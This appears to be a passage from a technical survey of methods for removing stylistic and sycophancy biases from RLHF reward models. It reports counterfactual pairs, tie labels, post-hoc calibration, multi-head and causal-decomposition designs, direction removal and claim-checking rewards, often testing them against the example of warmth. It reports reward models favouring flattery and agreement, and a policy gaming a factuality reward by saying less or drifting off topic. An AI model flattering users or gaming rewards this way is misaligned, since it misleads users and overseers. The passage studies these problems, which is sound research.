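Instead of deleting pairs, a developer can add new ones that contradict the bias. This is called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried it on five features:

- length, meaning wordiness that adds little information
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon that the reader doesn't need
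- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones
- sycophancy, which here includes flattering wording as well as agreement with the user

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. As in RATE, the two rewrites were compared with each other and the original was ignored. Three people chose the better rewrite in each pair, and the majority choice was the human standard.

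Two measures compare a reward model with these choices. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model chooses the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often the model and the majority disagree. The two can differ widely. If the model and the majority each choose the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, both have a skew of 50% and miscalibration is 100%. A model that chose at random would have a miscalibration of about 50%.

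Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, averaged 39.4% across the five features and were above 50% for jargon and vagueness. On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about 50% of the time, the reward models slightly less often, and three LLM judges about 75–85% of the time.

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These imbalances could lead a reward model to give higher scores to lists and technical terms, but they could also arise because the structured and technical answers were better. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that biased pairs cause biased scores, because they added the biased pairs themselves.

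For the correction, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and left the label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
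|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The researchers themselves provided the human standard for vagueness, because the questions required expert knowledge.

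The sycophancy result is the most relevant to warmth but also the hardest to interpret. The three raters scored 74.1% on the paper's scale of agreement, while three people choosing at random would score 75%. The raters' majority choice is therefore a poor standard for sycophancy, and a 3.8-point rise in disagreement with it means little.

### Why the correction can go too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the higher miscalibration for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. The form of the added pairs makes overcorrection likely. Applied to warmth in the example about the cold, the method would produce this pair:

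- Preferred: "No. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold."
- Rejected: "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics will shorten a cold, happily. I really hope you feel better soon!"

Let a be the reward model's weight on correctness and b its weight on each of the three steps of warmth. The loss for this pair is −log σ(a − 3b). With a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, the loss is 0.85. Training can reduce it by raising a, which is desirable, or by lowering b.

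However, lowering b still reduces the loss after b reaches zero, so the reward model can learn to penalize warmth. The additional training for sycophancy used only pairs in which the more agreeable answer lost, so none of them counteracted this effect.

Adding the mirror image of each pair would help. In the cold example, the correct warm answer would be preferred to the wrong plain one, with a loss of −log σ(a + 3b). When b is zero, the two pairs push b equally hard in opposite directions, so only a, the weight on correctness, grows.

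He et al. also edited rejected answers to include the flaws they had found in reward models, but added a check. For each flaw, they drew 500 ordinary pairs, had GPT-4o make the smallest edit that would introduce it, and used a second GPT-4o call to validate the result. After this check and a limit on length, 775 pairs remained for RM-Mistral-7B. The check can catch failed edits, but training on these pairs still pushes the reward model only against the feature.

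Correcting some biases can also make others worse. Zhang and colleagues compared the reward model FsfairX with OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had retrained on data designed to remove several biases. The retrained model chose bold text less often (77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%). Its mild preference for answers with an affirmative opening such as "Sure" (chosen 59.5% of the time) became a stronger preference against them (30.5%).

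### Pairs that differ in substance and pairs that differ in style

A tie label avoids this one-sided pressure by training the reward model to score both versions equally. Crome, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines ties with pairs that differ in a substantive attribute such as factuality.

To make a substantive pair, Crome has a language model identify the attributes that matter for a question, then improve or worsen an answer on one of them. The better version must win. For the cold question, changing the factual claim in the warm answer gives:

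- Preferred: "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold, I'm afraid. I really hope you feel better soon!"
- Rejected: "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics will shorten a cold, happily. I really hope you feel better soon!"

The loss is the usual −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. With scores of 2.7 and 1.5, Δ is 1.2 and the loss is 0.26. The two answers are equally warm, so training can reduce the loss only by giving more weight to correctness.

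A style-only pair makes the same claim in two tones:

- "No. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold."
- "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold, I'm afraid. I really hope you feel better soon!"

The label is a tie, and the loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is the average of the losses for the two possible labels. It is smallest when Δ is zero, where it equals log 2, or 0.69. The warm answer currently scores 1.5 more than the plain one, so the loss is 0.95. Training reduces it by shrinking the weight on warmth towards zero, and a penalty for warmth would raise the loss again. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would push the scores apart, contrary to the paper's own description.)

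Adding ties reduces the warmth bonus but doesn't remove it if the original labels still favour warmth. Suppose raters choose the warm version of a correct answer 82% of the time, as the weight of 0.5 implies. Adding an equal number of ties, each counted as half a win for each version, would lower the combined figure to 66%. The learned weight on warmth would fall from 0.5 to about 0.22.

Tie labels would reduce leakage, but they would also train the reward model to ignore every preference for warmth, including legitimate ones such as that of the user panicking about a presentation. The developer has to choose which prompts should have ties.

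Crome creates its default ties by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question, rather than by using same-claim pairs. If the question were how to change a bicycle tyre, the warm and plain answers about antibiotics would be equally useless, so neither should score higher. This method does not require rewriting the answers' tone or listing style features to correct. But it assumes that a reward model that learns to ignore warmth in irrelevant answers will also ignore it in relevant ones.

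The researchers tested two alternatives closer to the style-only pair above. One paraphrases an answer and labels the two versions a tie. The other rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in substance but keeps its original style. They warn that either rewrite may accidentally change the substance, and the tie label would then train the reward model to ignore a real difference.

All the versions with ties were more robust than a version with only substantive pairs. The unrelated-question ties gave the best results on RewardBench, while ties between answers with the same content did best on reWordBench, which changes the text in ways that should not affect its quality, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant material. The reWordBench result suggests that same-content ties are worth testing on warmth.

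Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. More than half of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. Another augmentation method, RRM, averaged 83.5% and did better than Crome on the hardest chat questions.

The researchers also used Crome for best-of-n selection. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection for 44.8% of prompts and an ordinary reward model's for 21.9%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of whether a method has removed stylistic bias, because GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured formatted versions of the same text in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The GSM8K results are more informative because the answers are either right or wrong. Crome selected correct answers more often than either an ordinary reward model or RRM.

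### Subtracting style from a finished score

A developer can also correct scores without retraining. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of two parts:

r = q + g(s)

Here q is the answer's quality, s is a measured style feature such as length, and g(s) is the bonus the reward model gives for that feature. The correction has three steps:

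1. Score a large set of answers and measure the feature in each one.
2. Estimate the average score at each value of the feature, using a regression that gives the most weight to answers with similar values.
3. Subtract this estimate from every answer's score.

The correction adjusted 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred examples were enough to produce an improvement. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and RewardBench scores rose by about three points. Correcting for the number of lists gave a smaller gain of 1.9 points.

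Part of the gain on RewardBench comes from how the benchmark was built. Always choosing the shorter answer would give 60% accuracy overall and 90% on the hardest chat questions. The best results came from subtracting 40% more than the estimated length bonus, which makes the reward model favour shorter answers.

The main assumption is that average quality does not vary with the feature. When it does, the regression attributes some of the quality to style and subtracts that too. In the earlier example where 90% of warm answers and 50% of plain ones are correct, the regression would estimate the warmth bonus at 1.98 instead of the true 1.5.

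| Answer | Original score | After subtracting the true bonus | After subtracting the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, warm | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Wrong, warm | 1.5 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Correct, plain | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the true bonus would leave only correctness, but the estimate is 0.48 too high, so subtracting it penalizes every warm answer by that amount. The correct warm answer now scores below the correct plain one, and it leads the wrong plain answer by only 0.72 instead of the 1.2 that correctness should add. If every warm answer were correct and every plain one wrong, that lead would disappear and the scores would contain no information about correctness.

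The regression instead underestimates the bonus for warmth when warm answers are less accurate than plain ones. If 50% of warm answers and 90% of plain ones were correct, it would estimate the bonus at only 1.02, and a warm answer would keep an undeserved advantage of 0.48.

Arena's style control can make the same mistake because it also leaves out correctness. Adding correctness to the regression would solve the problem in this example, but someone would have to check the facts in each answer. Another option is to estimate the bonus from pairs of answers that make the same claims in different tones, then subtract that estimate.

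Even an accurate average of warmth's effect on scores may be the wrong amount to subtract. If warmth adds 0.5 to correct answers and 2.5 to wrong ones, subtracting the average of 1.5 can still leave a warm wrong answer ahead of the correct one, with a score of 1.0 against 0.2.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about quality can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. They suggest multiplying the estimated bonus by a constant before subtracting it. That lets a developer weaken or strengthen the correction, but choosing the constant requires some prior knowledge of how the feature relates to quality.

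### Tests on warmth and on trained policies

None of these corrections has been tested directly on warmth. The table lists what each study tested and whether it measured accuracy after training a policy with the corrected reward model.

| Study | Features | Policy trained with the correction | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (deletion) | Bold type, lists | Yes, with DPO | Not measured |
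| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length, structure, jargon, vagueness, sycophancy | No | Not measured |
| *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | General changes such as paraphrasing | No; best-of-n selection only | GSM8K, for the selected answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Length, markdown | Yes, with DPO, for length only | Average of eight benchmarks |

Sycophancy comes closest to warmth, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, so the rewrites changed both agreement and tone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) runs a narrower test by adding the sentence "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training answers, for example 40%. The sentence expresses agreement without sympathy, so a reward model that learned to ignore it might still favour a warm tone. The paper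 also notes that most of the earlier correction methods it considered were designed mainly for length.

In the DPO experiments by Huang and colleagues, correcting the scores for length improved the policies' answers, as judged by GPT-4. For Llama-3-8B trained with one reward model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 41.0% with the original scores to 50.5% with the corrected ones. The average answer length fell from 2,438 to 1,858 characters.

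DPO lowered the average score on the eight benchmarks, from 63.7 to 55.3 in the worst case, and the length correction reduced these losses. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, maths, common sense and following instructions. The researchers report only the average, so an eight-point drop on one benchmark would appear as a one-point drop if the other scores stayed the same.

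## Separating content from style inside the reward model

A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and a final layer combines these numbers into one score. Some methods correct the training pairs or the finished scores and leave this structure unchanged. Others change the structure, either by sending style information to a separate output or by removing that information before the model computes the score.

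### A separate output for length

The simplest design gives the model two final layers, called heads, which read the same hidden state. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used one head for quality and the other for length. During training, the full score is the sum of the two outputs:

r = r_Q + r_L

The researchers trained this sum on ordinary preference pairs with the usual loss, and added the term

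|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. After training, the researchers discarded the length head and used only r_Q as the reward.

The quality head's reward had almost no correlation with length. Language models used as judges often favour long answers, so the researchers compared policies at equal answer lengths. Policies trained with the quality head did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, under two reinforcement learning algorithms. Subtracting a length penalty during reinforcement learning also helped, but less.

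To apply the design to warmth, a developer would need a warmth rating for every training answer in place of L. The quality head would then make the same error as the regression that subtracts style from finished scores. Suppose again that a correct answer earns 1.2 points, a warm one earns 1.5, and 90% of warm answers are correct compared with 50% of the others. To keep the quality score uncorrelated with warmth, the warmth head's output must include the points for the extra correctness as well as the 1.5 for warmth. The quality head would therefore penalize every warm answer by 0.48 points, as the regression did.

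Zero correlation also rules out only a linear relationship. A quality head could score moderately warm answers highest, score cold and effusive answers equally low, and still have no correlation with warmth.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues needed to measure length because, as they note, a model cannot learn to separate two hidden causes without supervision or further assumptions. For the same reason, the effect of tone cannot be identified from preference labels.

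### Nineteen labelled scores

A developer can also collect separate ratings for each quality of an answer and train one output for each quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM this way in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a new final layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets.

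To combine the 19 outputs into a single score, a small "gating" network reads the prompt and assigns each output a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The network can put most of the weight on safety when a request invites a dangerous answer, and on helpfulness when the prompt is a maths question. The researchers trained the gating network on preference pairs.

Most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so the researchers adjusted each one before combining them:

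r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted output was uncorrelated with the verbosity output on UltraFeedback. If longer answers in that dataset were also better, the adjustment also removed some credit for quality.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. On the hardest chat questions, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. The new layers also learned from much additional data, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

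None of ArmoRM's 19 outputs measures warmth or tone. Five concern code, and the others cover qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty, coherence and safety. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity relies on its verbosity output, so correcting for warmth in the same way would first require warmth ratings. Without them, any preference the raters have for warmth affects outputs such as helpfulness or overall quality. The gating network can make this worse, because it learns to give more weight to the outputs that best predict the raters' choices.

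ArmoRM has outputs for truthfulness and honesty, but framing still influenced its combined score when Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence.

### Whether a correctness score measures correctness

A reward model's "correctness" output learns to predict the scores that raters gave for correctness. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness. The table shows how closely the other four ratings tracked helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in the older HelpSteer dataset, which ArmoRM learned from.

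| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

A correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness ratings means that helpfulness accounts for about 89% of the variation in correctness. Someone who knew only an answer's helpfulness rating could typically predict its correctness rating to within about 0.4 points. A correctness head could therefore fit its training data well by predicting helpfulness instead.

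Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness now matters more to helpfulness because newer models almost always write coherently. That is plausible, since a false answer is rarely useful. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness may also have strengthened because averaging several people's ratings reduced noise, whereas HelpSteer had only one rater per answer.

Raters may judge an answer's accuracy from their general opinion of it. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked more factual errors in answers that were merely irrelevant. If warmth improves raters' general opinion, their correctness ratings would partly reflect warmth, and so would the correctness scores from a reward model head trained on those ratings. The HelpSteer2 guidelines also treat correctness and completeness as one attribute, so a true answer that leaves something out can get a low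 rating.

The results on RM-Bench fit this concern. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on HelpSteer2, and the model's correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in maths and code. HelpSteer2's raters had no expertise in code, so the researchers had filtered out most prompts that contained it, which gave the correctness head little chance to learn what makes a program correct.

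*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, traced how the scores of two answers diverge across the layers of ArmoRM. On average, the gap reached half its final size at an earlier layer for pairs that differed in correctness than for pairs that differed in other ways. However, that layer varied widely between pairs, and a gap that appears early can still favor the worse answer.

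A direct test would use counterfactual pairs that differ in one fact. The correctness head's score should change between the two versions, while the other heads' scores should mostly stay the same. Adding sympathy to both versions should then leave the correctness scores unchanged. Attributes closer to style may be harder to train on. Raters in HelpSteer2 agreed well on correctness (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less on verbosity (0.55) and complexity (0.43), and ratings of warmth could be just as noisy.

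### Letting training find the style part

*ODIN* and ArmoRM both require someone to name the unwanted feature and measure it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, converts the hidden state h into two shorter lists of numbers, z_c and z_n. z_c is meant to hold whatever truly drives people's preferences, and z_n everything else, such as length and style. The reward head receives only z_c.

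Nothing in this layout forces the right information into the right list, so the training loss has several terms:

- A preference loss rewards z_c for predicting which answer people chose.
- A "bottleneck" penalty charges z_c for the information it carries, which discourages it from keeping anything it doesn't need. A similar penalty limits z_n.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two lists together to be enough to rebuild h, so that information squeezed out of z_c has to go into z_n.
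- An adversary, which is a second small predictor, tries to guess people's choices from z_n alone.

The adversary learns in the usual way, but the training procedure reverses its learning signal before passing it back to the rest of the network, so the network makes the opposite of any change that would help the adversary. If the training works, z_n becomes useless for predicting preferences.

These terms sort information by whether it predicts the labels, not by whether it should. In the example of the cold, raters choose warm answers more often, so warmth helps predict their choices. The preference loss therefore favors keeping warmth in z_c, and the adversary pushes it out of z_n. If raters strongly and consistently prefer warmth, it would then count as a "causal" factor. The terms clearly favor putting a feature in the style part only if it predicts preferences weakly or not at all.

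In the experiments, CausalRM predicted people's choices slightly better than competing models. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On four other dialogue datasets, it averaged 62.3%, compared with 59.7%.

The researchers also trained policies with each reward model. On problems from GSM8K and MATH, the policy trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, the best of the other methods. Final answers in maths are a good check on accuracy but hardly involve tone. In dialogue, a language model rated the CausalRM policy's answers better in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy's better in 12%, though style may have influenced its ratings.

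To test for "sycophantic bias", Yang, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it before 30% of each kind, so it no longer indicated which answer was chosen.

| Reward model | Accuracy, ordinary training and test data | Accuracy with the inserted phrase |
|---|---|---|
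| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM (bottleneck only) | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The standard model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely. If the insertions were independent, 42% of the test pairs had the phrase in exactly one answer. A model that always chose that answer, and kept its usual accuracy on the other pairs, would be correct about 62% of the time.

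CausalRM did better than its training terms would suggest. In the altered training data, when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one about 94% of the time, so the phrase predicted the labels very well. The bottleneck may explain much of the improvement, since InfoRM, which has a bottleneck but no separate style part, also lost much less than the standard model.

However, the test provides little evidence about agreement or warmth. The phrase is a promise to comply with a request, but it doesn't endorse a belief or express sympathy. It is also the same five words every time, whereas warmth can take many forms and often runs through a whole answer.

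### Rebuilding the question from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, started from the prompt. An answer that addresses a question should contain enough information to work out roughly what the question was, and flattery or padding shouldn't add to it. Their method, CARP, measures how well a simple model can rebuild the prompt from the answer:

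1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models.
2. Use a network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each answer by a small set of active features, 192 in this case.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict, from those features, the list of numbers by which Llama-3-8B represents the prompt.
4. Measure the squared distance between the prediction and the true representation. A small error, s, means that the answer stays close to the prompt.

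The four answers share a prompt but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the decoder's output depends almost entirely on the prompt's intent. One assumption is that stylistic features are independent of the prompt. Warmth doesn't meet this assumption, because people who write in distress tend to get sympathetic replies. If all four models offer sympathy to a distressed user, the sympathy is part of what the answers have in common.

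Lu and colleagues then add the error to the preference loss when they train a reward model:

−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

The subscripts c and r stand for the chosen and rejected answers, and k sets the strength of the correction. When the reward model scores both answers equally, ordinary training pushes their scores apart with a force of 0.50. If the chosen answer is further from the prompt than the rejected one, and the added term is +1, the force drops to 0.27. If the chosen answer is closer, and the term is −1, the force rises to 0.73. The trained model's score is approximately the ordinary score minus k times the error.

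#### Results on agreeable tone

To test the decoder, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred answers while keeping the facts, making about half longer and half more sycophantic. The original had a smaller error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Training with only one answer per prompt lowered this to 79.3%, which supports using several.

The published figure combines longer rewrites with sycophantic ones, so the decoder's success rate on sycophantic rewrites alone could be anywhere from about 75% to 100%. It would be about 75% if the decoder had favoured the original over every longer rewrite.

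A measure that ignored style would give both versions about the same error and favour the original about half the time, not 87.7% of the time. The decoder penalizes the rewrites, which may be useful against flattery but could also count against legitimate sympathy. Because each original is compared with a single rewrite, the penalty may also reflect other changes that GPT-4o-mini made.

Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test for length on the finished reward models. As in RATE, they compared a lengthened answer with the same answer shortened again. The standard 9-billion-parameter model scored the longer version higher 24.6% of the time, and the CARP model did so 48.0% of the time, close to an even split. They did not run the equivalent test for agreeable tone, so the evidence on tone covers only the decoder, not the reward model trained with it.

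#### Results on benchmarks

| RewardBench category | Standard, 9B | CARP, 9B | Standard, 2B | CARP, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 94.7% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Hard chat | 63.4% | 68.9% | 54.8% | 59.0% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 88.2% | 83.2% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 89.9% | 66.2% | 71.6% |
| All pairs | 83.2% | 86.8% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The abstract gives the rise from 83.22% to 86.83% for both model sizes, but that is the larger model's result. With the smaller model, the augmentation method RRM did better overall, at 75.5%. In best-of-n selection from eight candidates, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

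The design weakens performance on safety because a refusal departs from the harmful prompt and so has a large error. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by turning off the correction for the 7% of training pairs with the most extreme differences.

They also acknowledge that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false. The question is equally easy to infer from "Antibiotics will shorten a cold" and "Antibiotics won't shorten a cold". The decoder chose the preferred answer over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance, so any knowledge of the facts has to come from the preference labels. Sympathetic wording could even reduce the error, because "I'm so sorry you've had a cold for two days" repeats more of the prompt than "No" does.

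### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalize padded answers and hedges. They also tried to remove these biases from finished models, using a method that treats a bias as a direction in the hidden state and needs no retraining.

To find the direction for hedging, they averaged the hidden states of the hedged and the direct versions of the same answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is the direction p. The method then replaces each hidden state h with

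h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where p·h is how far h extends in that direction and α is the strength of the removal. At α = 1, nothing in that direction remains. If the final layer computes the score as u·h, the score falls by α(p·h)(u·p), which is the amount of the feature in the answer times the weight the reward model gave it.

If the warm examples used to find the warmth direction are correct more often than the plain ones, removing that direction also removes some of the reward for correctness. Imagine a hidden state with only two numbers, one for correctness and one for warmth, and a final layer that adds 1.2 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a warm one. If the warm and plain examples make the same claims, the direction between them captures only warmth, and removing it leaves 1.2 points for correctness and none for warmth. But if 90% of the warm examples and 50% of the plain ones are correct,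 the direction also includes correctness. Removing it would cut the reward for correctness to 0.52 points and turn the bonus for warmth into a penalty of 0.21.

#### Length and hedging

Fein and colleagues found that biases related to length, hedging and an answer's position in a list could be at least partly corrected. An older model's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with length, and removing the length direction reduced the correlation to 0.07. For models that penalized long answers, the same procedure slightly raised those answers' scores, so it can correct a length bias in either direction.

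The researchers also checked whether the correction still works in best-of-n selection, where only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. With 64 answers to each maths problem, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007. The selected answer was correct for 62.8% of problems, up from 62.1%. On general prompts, the correction did better than the regression-based method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates a single relationship between length and score across all prompts.

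Removing the hedging direction made all five models more willing to choose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%. Removing the directions for all three biases lowered it to 69.3%.

Stated confidence was harder to remove safely. The researchers added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the level a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy on that question. A higher correlation is better.

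| Reward model | Before | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for the first model but eliminated most of it for the two Llama models, whose preferences about confidence had been fairly informative. Confidence conveys content as well as tone, so removing its direction removes both. A developer would have to choose how much of the direction to remove for each model, using questions with known answers.

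#### Agreement with the user

This method did not correct the reward models' tendency to favor agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model ranked correctly before adding the user's suggested answer. An ideal model would agree with every correct suggestion and no wrong ones.

| Reward model | Agreed with wrong suggestions | Agreed with correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
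| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. This makes sense if the direction encodes whether an answer matches the user's view but not whether that view is true.

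The other bias they consider resistant favors the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models, they measured how typical an answer was of that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A model's style shows up differently across prompts, so it may have no single direction to remove.

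It is unclear whether warmth would behave like hedging or like agreement. Like hedging, sympathy often uses recognizable phrases, and a developer could easily make matched pairs with and without it. But in Yang, Zehr and colleagues' study of training stages, the internal pattern for agreement also seemed to respond to cheerful wording. If a reward model represents warmth and agreement in overlapping ways, removing one would also change how it treats the other.

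### What each method needs to know and what it may delete

| Method | Needed in advance | What it may delete or keep by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | A measurement of the style feature for every answer | Deletes credit for quality that accompanies the feature |
| ArmoRM | Ratings of every attribute, including the unwanted one | Keeps any bias in the ratings; deletes quality that accompanies verbosity |
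| CausalRM | No named feature | Keeps a style that raters consistently prefer; may delete content that rarely affects their choices |
| CARP | No named feature, but several answers to each prompt | Keeps false answers that stay on topic; deletes credit for justified refusals |
| Removing a direction | Matched examples with and without the feature | Deletes useful information that shares the direction |

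CausalRM and CARP don't need a named feature, but each relies on an assumption about style that warmth fits poorly. CausalRM works best when style doesn't predict what raters choose, and CARP works best when style doesn't depend on the prompt.

For warmth, matched examples are probably the easiest of these requirements to meet. A few hundred answers, each written in both a plain and a sympathetic tone, would be enough to look for a warmth direction, and the same pairs could show whether a correctness head's score changes when only the tone does. Removing the direction, like using tie labels, would also remove the reward for sympathy where users reasonably want it. Of these designs, only ArmoRM has a gating network that adjusts its weights to the prompt, and it would need a warmth output before it could adjust how much warmth counts for each prompt.

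## Checking facts separately and combining the result with a tone score

A reward model's correctness head learns from people's ratings, so if tone affected those ratings, it can also affect the head's scores. A developer can avoid this by checking an answer's claims against reference documents instead and scoring tone separately. But training needs a single reward, and some ways of combining the two scores still let warmth outweigh errors.

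### Scoring the share of supported claims

A claim-checking reward takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. A search engine looks for documents that bear on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the documents support each claim. The score is the share of claims they support.

Suppose an answer about the cold reads: "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics will shorten a cold, happily. Viruses cause colds, and most clear up by themselves." The sympathy contains nothing to check, so the first step removes it. Sources support two of the three remaining claims, so the answer scores 2/3 with or without the sympathy. Hedges and reassurance are harder. If the first step turns "probably won't help" into "won't help", the checker judges a stronger claim than the answer made.

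Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used an existing claim checker, VeriScore, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. If an answer makes T claims and the sources support F of them, the reward is

r = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference.

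The last two terms are included because a policy can raise its share of supported claims by saying less. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers, the share rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. A policy can also drift off topic. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

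The table shows the results of reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward, averaged over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
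| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

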